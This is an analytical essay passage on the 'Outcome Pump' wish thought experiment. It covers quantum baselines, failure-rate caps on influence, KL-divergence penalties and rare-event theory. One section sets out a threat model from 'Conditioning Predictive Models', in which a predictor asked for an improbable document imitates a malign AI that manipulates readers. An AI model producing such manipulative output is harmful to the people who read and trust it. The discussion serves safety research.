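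I don't think we can settle this by distance alone. The quantum probability of a route depends on both how many different accidents could start it and how small each would have to be. If a thousand slightly different disturbances would each lead the mother to notice a clear staircase, and only one would ignite the gas, the staircase may be the more probable route even if each of its disturbances is somewhat less likely than the one that ignites the gas. Nobody in the discussion had a way of counting these disturbances, and Habryka said he couldn't prove his guess and didn't trust his reasoning about such extreme improbabilities.

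Another reply is that the results might be bizarre, but the wish isn't really at fault if someone has built a machine that draws outcomes from an inhuman distribution. Habryka accepted this description and said it was roughly how he read the story. He considered physics a bizarre and inhuman distribution, along with many others that one might draw from. He expected an advanced AI's choices to be strange too, because many of its constraints would be physical.

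That answer changes the lesson of the story. Yudkowsky's point was that the wish left out most of what the user valued. But leaving something out does harm only when the distribution supplies a harmful outcome. If the outcome were drawn from ordinary human rescues, the same vague wish would usually turn out well. The dispute therefore also matters for choosing a quantilizer's baseline, because designers can try to pick a distribution of familiar actions instead of taking whatever physics provides.

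### How much is left to chance

Kwa and Habryka's disagreement about the burning building led to two more questions in January 2024. The first, which Kwa (2024) posed in *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election?*, was whether an observer who knew everything except the results of future quantum events could predict the winner of the US presidential election with more than 99.9% confidence. Kwa thought not, because radioactive decays shift nearby particles by a few nanometres and chaotic systems amplify those shifts exponentially. Habryka thought the observer could, because a system as large as the world should contain many stable patterns that people haven't noticed.

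In a rough calculation, Kwa assumed that forecasts of the winning margin have a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes and that only 10% of the variance is truly random. The standard deviation is then about 72 votes for the predictable part and 24 for the random part. If the predictable factors put one candidate ahead by 72 votes, the random factors would have to shift the result by three of their own standard deviations to reverse it, which happens slightly more than 0.1% of the time. The chance of a reversal is much higher in a closer race, and averages about 10% over all possible leads. These figures depend on the assumption that 10% of the variance is random, which is close to what Habryka disputed.

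One respondent, faul_sname, gave the example of the 2000 election, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. Two inches of rain on a single strongly Republican county would have cut George W. Bush's lead by an estimated 634 votes. Another respondent, Steven Byrnes, put the chance that the 2028 election would be close enough for accidents to decide it at 10% or more, and the chance that fresh quantum randomness would in that case change the winner at 1% or more. Multiplying the two minimums gives Kwa's figure of 0.1%, but Byrnes's own guess for the combined chance was between 1% and 10%.

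Other respondents explained why most small accidents make no difference. If a hundred million voters each behaved slightly randomly and independently, the random differences would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 10,000 votes, or 0.01%, far less than the 2020 margin of about 4.5%. Chance can matter only if it affects many voters at once, as a storm does, or one very important person, as a candidate's death does. Another respondent compared people to workers building a house. If someone nudges a plank in the pile, the workers still put it, or another just like it, where it belongs.

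Because 0.1% is such a low bar, Kwa is probably right about the election. But that is little help to the mother. Kwa assumed that disturbances in the weather double about every four days. At that rate, a disturbance grows a million billion times, the ratio of 1,000 kilometres to a nanometre, in about 200 days, but by only about a quarter of one percent in 20 minutes. If the device has to work through the weather, it can swing an election years away but can't bring rain to a fire that is already burning.

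Smaller systems can diverge much faster. Kwa (2024), in *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, imagined a box one metre across containing a mole of argon, or about 600 billion trillion atoms. A forecaster knows the position and velocity of every atom, except that one atom's position is off by an angstrom, about the width of an atom. Kwa asked whether the forecaster could predict, with more than 51% accuracy, which half of the box would hold more atoms 20 seconds later. Kwa said no, since each atom would have collided with others millions of times by then. Habryka said yes, with over 99.999% accuracy, because some structure should survive among so many atoms.

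One respondent to *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* used published figures for how fast such systems diverge to estimate that the error would reach its maximum within about a tenth of a second. Others pointed to sound waves, which involve huge numbers of atoms. Moving one atom barely changes such a wave, so the forecaster could still use the waves if they lasted 20 seconds. But collisions keep adding new waves of about the same tiny size, which the forecaster couldn't predict.

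Nobody in the discussion worked out how quickly the waves would fade. The textbook formula for sound absorption suggests that the slowest wave in a box whose walls absorb nothing would keep most of its strength for 20 seconds. If so, the forecaster could probably beat 51% but probably not reach 99.999%. Kwa would still be right about the individual atoms, whose paths become unpredictable almost at once.

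A burning building contains both sorts of process. Flames and smoke are chaotic, so within seconds chance could affect which way a draught blows or when a beam gives way. The position of the nearest fire engine is much more like the builders' plank, because a small disturbance won't make the crew set out, and they will correct for any they meet on the way. This partly supports Habryka's view, since over a few minutes the quantum baseline may give little probability to a rescue that wasn't already coming. But it doesn't show that an explosion is the most likely alternative. A spark can ignite gas that has already leaked, but a sound pipe won't start leaking because a few particles moved, and a change in the smoke could just as well clear a way to the door.

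People can also deliberately add chance to events. Replying to the election question, Gwern imagined someone who stakes a million dollars on a thousand-to-one bet decided by a quantum random number generator and gives any winnings to a candidate. If a billion dollars would turn an even race into a certain victory, the bet makes the election 0.05% random.

The user of the Outcome Pump could do something similar by connecting such a generator to a phone and letting it pick a local number to dial. Suppose one number in a thousand would reach somebody who could get the mother out. A rescue then has a baseline chance of one in a thousand, compared with one in ten billion for the explosion. The 99.9% setting would save her about half the time, and a stricter one nearly always. So the physical baseline can be changed, and a user who understood the device could give it a harmless way to reach the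 goal.

### When extra conditions help

Forbidding bad routes one at a time looked hopeless for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring route left. It works much better with a device that reweights a baseline in which good routes are common, because most of the probability taken from a forbidden route goes to ordinary rescues. Conditions can also rule out many bad routes together. Each one multiplies the odds of a good outcome over a bad one by

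(share of good outcomes that meet the condition) / (share of bad outcomes that meet it)

The Regret Button is a condition of this kind. Suppose that a user whose mother has died in an explosion presses the button 99 times out of 100, that a beam kills the user first the other time, and that nobody presses it after a rescue. The button then makes explosions a hundred times rarer relative to rescues. With the 20-minute wish, the chance of an explosion falls from one in 300,000 to about one in 30 million. The beam in the story was an extra coincidence, and a device that reweights ordinary probabilities would be unlikely to produce both the explosion and the beam.

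The same button helps much less with the five-second wish. An explosion that also kills the user has a baseline chance of one in 100 billion, which is ten times the chance of a rescue that quick. With unlimited resets, the device would blow up the building about 91% of the time. Adding conditions might make a rescue the likelier outcome, but each one also makes the goal less likely and so raises the maximum factor, 1/p. If the user keeps adding them, the most common way to satisfy them all may be a fault in the scanners. Habryka expected the quantum baseline to have this problem in general, with more constraints leading to more extreme and unintended results.

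Conditions also fail when bad outcomes meet them as often as good ones. If a neighbour dies carrying the mother out, the mother is still alive, unhurt and 100 metres away, and a user who doesn't know about the neighbour won't press the button. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* warns that nobody can predict which of their values they will need to judge the route a genie takes, especially for wishes that reach further into the future or affect more of the world. Longer deadlines therefore allow more side effects that the user never thought to mention, as well as more ordinary routes to the goal. For a single rescue, the benefit of the ordinary routes is much larger than the added risk. Moving the deadline from five seconds to 20 minutes raises the baseline chance of a rescue from one in a trillion to 30%, which helps far more than any clause about explosions.

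## The view that influence ends where the device fails

The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* breaks down if the user asks for something too unlikely. Yudkowsky spends only a sentence on this and gives no figures. But if every such device has a breaking point, its influence is limited even when nobody has built in a limit.

The commenter who suggested replacing the time machine with a bomb also explained why a limit has to exist. The device needs sensors to detect whether the goal has occurred, and sensors sometimes err. Because the device conditions on what its sensors report, a history in which they wrongly report success escapes the reset just as a real success does. As the goal's probability falls towards that of such an error, the device becomes unreliable, and far below that point it hardly works at all.

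### False reports and breakdowns

In the earlier example, the wish is for the mother to be 100 metres away within five seconds. An explosion fulfils it once in a billion runs and a rescue once in a trillion. With perfect sensors and unlimited resets, the building nearly always blows up. But if the sensors wrongly report success once in 100 million runs, perhaps because they mistake a stranger down the street for the woman in the photograph, a false report is ten times as likely as an explosion. It ends the resets about 91% of the time, and the building blows up about 9% of the time.

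A false report does no damage itself, but it leaves the mother in the fire, and a user who believes it may stop calling for help. A breakdown affects the calculation in the same way and is usually easier to notice.

If each run has a chance p of reaching the goal and a chance f of a failure that ends the resets, then with unlimited resets:

chance of reaching the goal = p / (p + f)

A goal as likely as a failure therefore happens half the time. Every outcome that ends the resets becomes 1/(p + f) times as likely as before, which can never exceed 1/f, so the failure rate caps the device's influence without anyone having to design a cap. A device that fails once in 100 million runs can't multiply the chance of any outcome by more than 100 million, or about 26.6 bits, however many times it resets.

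However, the cap loosens as the device becomes better made. In *Time Travel and Computing*, Hans Moravec (1991) imagined using a time loop to solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A circuit checks whether a proposed trip is shorter than some limit. If it is, the circuit sends the same trip back in time as its own input. Otherwise, it sends back the next trip on the list. The loop is consistent only if the trip is short enough, so the answer appears as soon as someone switches the machine on.

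Suppose an Outcome Pump does this job by trying routes at random. Twenty cities allow about 61 million billion round trips. If only one is short enough, and the checking circuit passes a bad trip once in a trillion runs, wrong answers will outnumber the right one by about 60,000 to one. If a second, independent circuit also has to approve the trip, both will pass a bad one only once in a trillion trillion runs, and the right answer becomes about 16 million times as likely as a wrong one. Better checking removes the limit for this problem. It would also remove the limit for the five-second wish, but there the main effect would be to bring back the explosion.

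### When no success is possible

Moravec also considered loops with no consistent result. In his simplest example, a component turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and its output travels back in time to become its own input, so neither value works. If light beams of opposite phase represent the two values, they cancel, and Moravec expected the circuit never to switch on, like a ball that stays balanced on a knife edge. With a different encoding, the circuit would hover halfway between 0 and 1. An ordinary circuit would almost never stay there, because the slightest deviation would push it to one end. He wrote that such loops "make likely things that are otherwise nearly impossible" by ruling out the usual possibilities.

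Moravec's salesman machine fails in the same way. If the user sets the distance limit too low, the machine sticks in an undecided state. He used this to find the length of the shortest trip, which is the lowest limit at which the machine still gives an answer. He expected failures on a larger scale to be less tidy. Anyone who tried to prevent their own birth would have some odd accident, perhaps one that disabled the time machine.

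Seth Lloyd and colleagues (2011), in *Closed Timelike Curves via Postselection*, tested a small version of that last case with photons. They used postselection, which means keeping only the runs of an experiment that end in a chosen result, and so conditioning on that result. No photon travelled into the past. One property of each photon represented its present state and another represented its past self, and an optical component that could flip the state represented a gun aimed at the past self. In the runs the experimenters kept, the gun failed to fire.

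The theory behind the experiment implies that if a real loop worked this way, a tiny chance of a misfire would become a near certainty, because only a misfire is consistent. In the laboratory, the experimenters discarded the runs in which the gun worked, which did not make the gun any less reliable. A more reliable gun would have left them fewer runs to keep. With a perfect gun, the only runs left would be the false reports, in which the apparatus had made a mistake.

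### A harmless stop

If some failure is bound to come first, designers can try to choose which one. A commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* proposed replacing the Outcome Pump's scanners with a password and adding a random source that could end the resets on its own. The source would be "a limit on the improbability that this device causes". The commenter thought the remaining risks would be odd, such as a stroke that makes the user type the password while the mother is still inside, or an opponent of the device who demands the password at gunpoint.

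Suppose that the device in the five-second example keeps its imperfect scanners and gains a source that harmlessly switches it off once in 10 million runs. (The source would have to use quantum events, or every rerun might produce the same number.) The results with unlimited resets are:

| How the resets end | Perfect sensors | Sensors that can err | Sensors that can err, plus a harmless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
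| Harmless stop | – | – | 90.1% |
| False report | – | 90.9% | 9.0% |
| Explosion | 99.9% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Rescue | 0.1% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |

The same source hardly affects an easy wish. With 20 minutes and a 30% baseline chance of rescue, it interrupts about one use in three million. A stop is also evidence that every route to the goal, good or bad, was very improbable.

The right setting depends on which disasters the user wants to rule out. To keep a disaster with a baseline chance of d below a chance of t, whatever the wish, the source must have at least a d/t chance of stopping the device on each run. Keeping the one-in-a-billion explosion below one in a million requires a stopping chance of one in 1,000. But at that setting, a rescue with a baseline chance of one in 1,000 happens only about half the time.

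The stop also doesn't distinguish good routes from bad ones, and it protects the user only from disasters that are rarer than it is. In the earlier case of the collapsed stairs, a fatal jump had a baseline chance of one in 100, and a rescue had a chance of one in 10,000. Even the source that stops once in 1,000 runs would let the jump happen about 90% of the time.

It also depends on the user accepting a stop. Someone whose mother is in a fire will probably press Enter again. With the one-in-10-million source, about one attempt in ten ends in something other than a stop. Those attempts produce a false report 91% of the time and an explosion 9% of the time, the same chances the user would have had with no random source.

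Even without a second attempt, a user angry at the stop could cancel it by pressing the Regret Button. So the designers would have to disconnect the button once a stop occurs and lock the device long enough that the user looks for help elsewhere.

### Competing with other failures

A deliberate stop also has to be more likely than the harmful ways a device can fail. The physicists Holger Bech Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya faced this condition in a real proposal. In *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (2007), they speculated that nature disfavours histories in which people produce large numbers of Higgs bosons, so that any machine about to make them has bad luck. They thought the US Congress's cancellation of a giant collider in 1993 might be an example.

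To test this, they proposed that CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, draw a card from an enormous deck and follow its instructions. Nearly every card would let the collider run normally, and a very few would order restrictions or a complete shutdown. Drawing one of those few would be evidence of influence from the future, and it would also close the collider much more gently than an accident would.

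But suppose something did rule out every history in which the collider ran. If accidents and budget cuts had a 1% chance of closing it, and the shutdown card had a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, the card would account for only about one closure in 10,000. For the card to be the usual cause, its chance would have to be well above 1%, and no laboratory would take that risk with a multibillion-dollar machine to test a conjecture. A much rarer card could still provide striking evidence if it were drawn, but it would do little to prevent accidents.

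In September 2008, nine days after the first beam circulated, an electrical fault damaged the collider's magnets and shut it down for over a year. The next day, Yudkowsky (2008) asked, *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* The answer depends on how often such machines fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose the odds that a hidden force guarantees failure start at one in a billion. It takes about 30 failures in a row to bring the odds to even if half of all attempts fail anyway, but only nine if one in ten does. Physicists using the collider discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, which counts heavily against Nielsen and Ninomiya's conjecture.

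### Being sure of the setup

A plan can also fail because its user is wrong about the circumstances. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines a method of hunting that resembles an Outcome Pump without the time machine. The method relies on the self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who will ever live.

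Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam firmly resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave that morning. The baseline chance of a deer is one in 10,000. If no deer comes and two billion people eventually live, Adam's chance of being among the first two was one in a billion. If a deer comes, there will never be anyone but the two of them, so he was certain to be among the first two. The odds in favour of a deer are therefore one in 10,000 against one in a billion, or 100,000 to one.

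Bostrom argues that Adam could rationally expect the deer and still have no power over it. An outside observer with the same knowledge of the world would still put the chance at one in 10,000. Unlike the Outcome Pump, Adam's plan changes what he should believe rather than what happens, so the case isn't evidence that anyone could bring about improbable events this way. However, the case uses the same arithmetic as the pump and breaks down at a similar point.

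In a footnote, Bostrom asks whether Adam could ever know enough about his situation. A message from God might be fake, or Adam might be dreaming. Suppose the couple have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being infertile without knowing it. A morning with no deer and no descendants is then ten times as likely as a morning with a deer, so Adam should give a deer only about a 9% chance.

The same doubt hardly matters when the target is easier. Another of Bostrom's characters, Joe, is alone in the universe and builds a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless a quantum device outputs a zero, which it has a one-in-ten chance of doing. Even if the cloning machine has one chance in 1,000 of failing, Joe should be about 99% confident of a zero.

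To get a deer on ten mornings running, Adam would have to plan on having about 10⁴⁰ descendants if a deer failed to appear, by Bostrom's estimate. He would also have to be sure, to within about one part in 10⁴⁰, that nothing would prevent their births, and nobody can be that sure. Milan Ćirković suggested that such limits on knowledge might make the paradoxes less troubling. Bostrom replied that more realistic numbers would shrink the effect without removing it, and that people could spend a great deal of time and effort checking that all the conditions held. Such checking is another form of the travelling salesman's second circuit, and each successful check extends the range of events that the plan can seem to control.

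### Blocking the ordinary failures

Checking the device and building it more sturdily leave fewer ways for it to fail, but the remaining ways may be worse. Isaac Asimov joked about this decades before the Outcome Pump. *The Endochronic Properties of Resublimated Thiotimoline* (Asimov, 1948) parodied a chemistry paper about a compound that dissolves shortly before anyone adds water. In a 1960 sequel, which Gizmodo recounts, scientists link 77,000 of the instruments that time this reaction, so that the last sample dissolves long before the first gets wet. They then attempt a "Heisenberg failure" by letting the compound dissolve and withholding the water. The water arrives anyway, and in the story such attempts cause natural disasters, including Hurricane Diane, which struck the United States in 1955.

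A commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* remembered a story in which a compound that dissolves before water is added works as an Outcome Pump. After the compound dissolves, its owner adds the water only if satisfied with how things have turned out. If the owner withholds the water, a hurricane may wet the compound instead, but the effects are usually mild because water can reach an open dish in many ways. Serious damage is likely only if someone locks the compound in a very strong safe.

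Suppose, for illustration, that a spill has a chance of one in 1,000 and a flood one in a million. When the owner withholds the water, the spill supplies it 999 times out of 1,000. The safe, which was meant to prevent a failure, keeps out the spill, so the flood, the most destructive failure, now comes nearly every time.

The commenter also noticed a hole in the plot. If histories in which the compound stays dry are impossible, the most likely result is that nobody manages to lock it in the safe. Another commenter applied the same reasoning to the Outcome Pump and concluded that nobody would ever discover it, because every improbable wish it would later grant makes the histories in which it exists less likely. This assumes that a wish's improbability affects all of history, including the time before anyone switches the device on. *Time Machine as Existential Risk* considers a darker version,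 in which the protection against paradoxes destroys a civilization before it can build a time machine. But if the only requirement is that nobody finishes the machine, a lost grant or a design error would be enough, and either is far more likely than the end of a civilization.

Once the device exists, its owners can make its failures rarer. A third commenter suggested that Outcome Pumps might have to work in groups of two or three, each resetting time if another broke down. Suppose that a single pump breaks down once in a million runs and that its sensors never err. Given the five-second wish, it breaks down about 999 times out of 1,000 and blows up the building once. Three pumps that fail independently all break down together once in a billion billion runs. Given the same wish, they would blow up the building 99.9% of the time, so adding the extra pumps removes nearly all the protection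 that failure gave.

Independent faults then matter less than anything that can destroy all the pumps at once. The commenter wondered whether ten pumps spread around the world would invite a disaster from space that killed the planet. An asteroid large enough to do something close to that arrives perhaps once in 100 million years, which gives it a chance of about one in a trillion in any particular hour. If all ten pumps were pursuing a goal with a chance of one in a million billion, the asteroid would be 1,000 times as likely as success. (If the pumps can change only quantum events, they can't summon an asteroid that isn't already on its way, and some other shared cause would take its place.)

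Users could also get past the limit without asking for anything very improbable. Yudkowsky warned in the comments that people could use a powerful enough Outcome Pump to wish for more powerful ones. Suppose an engineer has one chance in 1,000 of finding a design that breaks down a tenth as often. A pump that fails once in a million runs would produce that design 99.9% of the time, and the improved pump could then be used to get the next improvement. After six such wishes, each well within the limit, the failure rate would be one in a trillion.

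A random stop that switched off every pump at once would come long before the asteroid, but people who link pumps to prevent interruptions have little reason to add one. Manufacturers might be more cautious. The commenter who proposed the groups of pumps expected commercial devices not to act whenever they couldn't avoid common dangers such as falls and extreme heat. Most wishes would go unfulfilled, and some people would die whom a device that did act might have saved, but the seller would avoid being complicit in a disaster.

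## The view that improbable outcomes cost more

A breakdown stops the Outcome Pump abruptly. A penalty that grows as outcomes become less probable would restrain an agent more gradually, because at some point the penalty would outweigh the value of the goal. To find that point, we need a formula for the penalty, and the usual choice is KL divergence from the baseline distribution.

### The least that certainty can cost

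Suppose that a goal has a baseline chance of p and that an agent makes it certain by conditioning. Every remaining outcome becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/p, so the KL divergence is simply the logarithm of that factor:

cost of certainty = log (1/p)

No other way of making the goal certain requires less influence. If the agent also changes the relative odds of the routes to the goal, it needs log (1/p) plus the divergence between its own mix of routes and the mix that conditioning would leave, and a divergence is never negative.

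In the invented figures for the burning building, the mother had a 10% chance of ending up outside, including a 6% chance that a neighbour carried her out. Making it certain that she ends up outside takes 3.3 bits, and making it certain that the neighbour carries her out takes 4.1, so a user who insists on the neighbour needs less than one extra bit. In the five-second wish, explosions outnumbered rescues by 1,000 to one, so insisting on a rescue would take ten extra bits.

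An agent can also settle for less than certainty. Raising the chance of the goal from p to q costs at least:

q × log (q/p) + (1 − q) × log ((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If p is one in a million, making the outcome certain takes 19.9 bits, raising its chance to 50% takes 9.0, and raising it to 1% takes only 0.12. The 50% chance takes less than half as many bits as certainty because KL divergence is an average. Half the time the agent succeeds, which counts as 18.9 bits, and half the time it fails, which counts as minus one bit because failure is now half as likely as it was.

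### When a goal is worth its price

Now give the agent a goal worth v and charge it c for every nat of divergence. The agent should keep raising the chance of success as long as the extra value exceeds the extra cost. Each further small rise costs c times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the agent has already multiplied the odds of success. It should therefore stop when c times that logarithm equals v, which gives:

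new odds of success = baseline odds × exp (v/c)

The multiplier on the odds grows with the goal's value, not its difficulty. If the goal is worth 6.9 nats, or about ten bits, the multiplier is 1,000. That turns an even chance into 99.9%, a one-in-1,000 chance into about 50%, and a one-in-a-million chance into about 0.1%. Another 6.9 nats of value would multiply the odds by another 1,000.

When outcomes differ in value, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to its baseline probability times exp(value/c). Two routes that the agent values equally get the same multiplier, so their relative odds don't change. Changing c alters the mother's chance of getting out, but the neighbour remains six times as likely as the explosion.

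That stops being true if the agent has even a slight preference between routes. Suppose it values an explosion 1% more than a rescue because the explosion puts her a little further away. If a rescue is worth ten bits, the preference is worth a tenth of a bit and raises the relative odds of an explosion by 7%. If the penalty for improbability falls so far that a rescue is worth 1,000 bits, the same preference is worth ten bits and multiplies those odds by about 1,000. A low penalty therefore magnifies the effect of small mistakes in what the agent values.

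The Outcome Pump with moderate settings behaves like this agent. A device that keeps every success and resets misses with probability r multiplies the odds of success by 1/(1 − r). Kwa's 99.9% setting therefore has the same effect as giving the agent a goal worth ten bits. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out that one can sample from such an agent's best policy without calculating the value of every option. Resetting is one way to do that, since the device only has to evaluate the current outcome.

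### Where the model comes from

Researchers in several fields arrived at this formula. Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull (2002) used it to model people who must make an effort to carry out their choices accurately. Emanuel Todorov (2009) used it for controllers, such as one that moves a robot's arm, that are penalized for pushing a system away from how it would move by itself. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) traces the same mathematics through game theory, economics and the physics of computation.

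Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived this view from axioms about the cost of thinking. Their decision-maker starts with a default policy and incurs a cost for changing it. It maximizes value minus cost, which they treat as the counterpart of free energy in physics. The higher the cost of a given change, the closer the decision-maker stays to its default. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) explains that it becomes a perfect maximizer if change has no cost and keeps its default if the cost is infinite.

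Free energy is also the guaranteed utility that the agent would accept instead of facing the decision. An agent that values success at ten bits would want 6.7 bits to give up a goal with a baseline chance of one in ten. It would give up a goal with a baseline chance of one in a billion for 1.5 millionths of a bit, so it has hardly any reason to resist someone who tells it to abandon a very hard goal.

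However, KL divergence penalises only improbability, so a rescue and an explosion with the same baseline chance receive the same penalty. It also gives an infinite penalty to anything the baseline rules out. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) illustrates this with several policies that all have infinite divergence from the default, although some look much closer to it than others. If a driver's default policy never exceeds 50 kilometres an hour, for example, driving at 51 and driving at 150 both receive an infinite penalty.

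### The least unlikely route

Requiring more influence for less probable outcomes does not change the relative odds of the routes to a goal, but those odds tend to become more lopsided as goals become more improbable. Large-deviations theory is the branch of probability that deals with very rare events, and a heading in *Sanov's Theorem*, an online introduction to the subject, sums up its main lesson as "Rare events happen in the least unlikely manner."

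Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and gets at least 700 heads. The number of heads will almost certainly be 700 or only slightly more. Getting exactly 750 is about 70 bits more improbable than getting exactly 700, which makes it roughly a billion trillion times less likely.

The general argument uses routes whose probabilities shrink exponentially as some number n, such as the number of tosses, grows. Suppose one route has a probability of about exp(−n) and another about exp(−1.2n). At n = 10 the first is about seven times as likely as the second. At n = 100 it is nearly 500 million times as likely, so the second hardly matters. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) states the general result that a rare event's probability comes mainly from its most probable element. *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences* (2025) applies this to causes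 and finds that, to leading order, an outcome is as probable as its most probable cause.

This result holds in the limit, and it is of little use when the routes are about equally improbable. In the burning building, for example, the explosion still had a 10% chance after conditioning. Many improbable routes can also be more likely in total than a single more probable one, if there are enough of them. Habryka's guess that the Outcome Pump would move particles by the smallest total distance is similar, but the theory predicts the least improbable route, which may not be the one with the least movement.

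The most likely route to an improbable outcome depends on how common large deviations are. Suppose two independent sources of noise must add up to ten. If both follow the bell curve, a deviation of size a has an improbability of a²/2 nats. Five from each source gives 25 nats in total, while ten from one and nothing from the other gives 50, so the shared route is about 70 billion times as likely. Now suppose each source exceeds a size x with a chance of 1/x², and the total must reach 1,000. Both sources exceed 500 about once in 60 billion tries, but a given source exceeds 1,000 by itself once in a million, so a single large jump is by far the likelier explanation.

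*Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves a version of this, called the catastrophe principle, for systems that change over time. When something rare happens in such a system, its history looks normal except for a few large jumps. This supports part of Kwa's argument about the burning building. A slightly early rescue needs only a little luck, such as a neighbour who happens to be awake. But no combination of small pieces of luck moves a person 100 metres in five seconds, so a device that must produce that outcome has to rely on something like an explosion.

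### Asking a predictor for something improbable

The same principle applies to AI systems that predict text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers what would happen if a language model were a very good predictor of what its data sources would show. Giving such a model the beginning of a document conditions it on that document existing, so it has to infer what sort of world would have produced the document.

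In one example, someone asks for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely source of such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022 it was almost certainly a computer, so the least unlikely explanation for the game had changed even though the request was the same.

Better knowledge can also lead a model to infer a more dramatic route to an outcome, by ruling out the ordinary ones. If a model knows little about Evan Hubinger and learns that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it may infer that he wanted to move home to his family. A model that knew him well would know that he grew up in the Bay Area, and might infer an earthquake instead, because earthquakes are hard to predict even for a model that knows a great deal.

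Their main worry is a request for a complete solution, written within the next year, to the problem of making advanced AI safe. People are very unlikely to produce one so soon. The model may therefore assign a higher probability to a malign superintelligent AI having written the document to manipulate its readers, and predict what such an AI would write. That prediction could be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent itself.

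Suppose the model assigns a one-in-10,000 chance that such an AI already exists, and that the AI would fake any document the user asked for. If people have a one-in-a-million chance of writing the solution, the AI is 100 times as likely to be the author. If the user asks for something people have a one-in-100 chance of writing, people are 100 times as likely. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the probability of the AI's existence sets a floor, and that asking for anything less probable should, on average, get the AI's output. They add that the floor is lower if the AI wouldn't always fake the document. If it did so only one time in 100, people and the AI would be equally likely to have written the one-in-a-million solution.

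The floor of one in 10,000 acts as a limit of 13.3 bits. Two separate requests, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, use ten bits each and stay within the limit. But if the user feeds the first answer into the second request, the total is 20 bits, and the AI becomes the more likely author. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues recommend many separate requests instead of a chain. Separate requests still carry a risk. If each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of returning a malign AI's work, about one in every 1,000 answers will be malign.

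They also suggest adding conditions that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the factories where computer chips are made. This helps with AIs that might be built later, but not with an AI that already exists and fakes the news of the disaster. It also uses up some of the budget. A penalty on divergence wouldn't help either. Once the malign AI is the most likely way to get the document, a larger penalty makes the document less likely to appear but no more likely to have a human author.

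An improbable document may have less alarming explanations. The model may treat it as a prompt that somebody typed in, and may continue with whatever else that person would have typed. This would be useless but harmless, like a false reading from the Outcome Pump's sensors. Hubinger and colleagues also allow that the model might predict text from a world in which safety research is further along, which would limit how strange its answers could get. Which explanation the model uses depends on how it has learned to interpret its input, and they were unsure about that.

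### Blind and stepwise search

Designers can penalize an agent by log (1/p) for bringing about an outcome of probability p. Whether agents face a similar penalty when nobody has built one in is a separate question.

Physical law does require a minimum energy to force an improbable outcome, and this minimum grows with each bit of improbability, but it is tiny. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world survives. If nobody knows the switch's position, forcing it to the right one means releasing one bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. At room temperature, this takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-in-a-billion outcome needs only about 30 times that, which is too little energy to stop anyone from pursuing it.

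The amount of work required matters much more. Suppose a plan has forty steps and a guess at each step has an even chance of being right. All forty guesses are right about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so an agent that learns only whether the whole plan worked will need about that many. If it can check each step and keep the ones that work, it will need two attempts per step on average, or 80 in total. The plan represents 40 bits of optimization power either way.

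There are many possibilities between these two, depending on how many steps the agent must get right before it finds out whether they worked:

| Steps between checks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 5 | 256 |
| 10 | 4,096 |
| 20 | About 2.1 million |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion |

The work is proportional to log(1/p), like the KL price, if each step is checked before the next. If the only check comes at the end, the work is proportional to 1/p, so each extra bit of improbability doubles it. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Shakespeare was able to write several dozen plays presumably because a writer can tell whether a line works before writing the rest of the play.

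*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends KL divergence as a stand-in for any resource, on the grounds that processing more information must take more of that resource. That may be true for a given agent using a given method, but it doesn't determine how much more. The same 40 bits can take 80 attempts or a trillion. Ortega and Braun's earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), left open how their measure of resource use relates to the time and memory a computer needs.

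An agent can therefore reach an improbable outcome with less effort if it finds a way to check its progress. The checks have to be reliable, though. If each step that passes has a 1% chance of being wrong, a forty-step plan is right about 67% of the time. If the chance is 10%, the plan is right only about 1.5% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which steps to fix. The check also has to detect progress. A computer can confirm that every line of a proof is valid without being able to detect whether the lines are getting closer to the theorem.

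### How much an agent has to know

An agent also needs information. A safe with a six-digit combination opens for one guess in a million, but it opens every time for someone who has seen the combination, which is 19.9 bits. One might suspect a general law that an agent can't overcome more bits of improbability than it has observed.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a law of roughly this kind. They measured control by how much it reduces the entropy of a system, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. Their theorem compares a controller that observes the system with one that acts without looking:

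largest reduction with observation ≤ largest reduction without it + bits observed

Their simplest example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either flip the state or leave it alone. Without observing the state, the controller can't make either one more likely. If it observes the state, which is one bit, it can flip a 0 and leave a 1, so the system always ends up at 1. But a controller that could force the system to 1 from either state wouldn't need to observe it, just as tilting a tray sends every marble to the same corner wherever it started.

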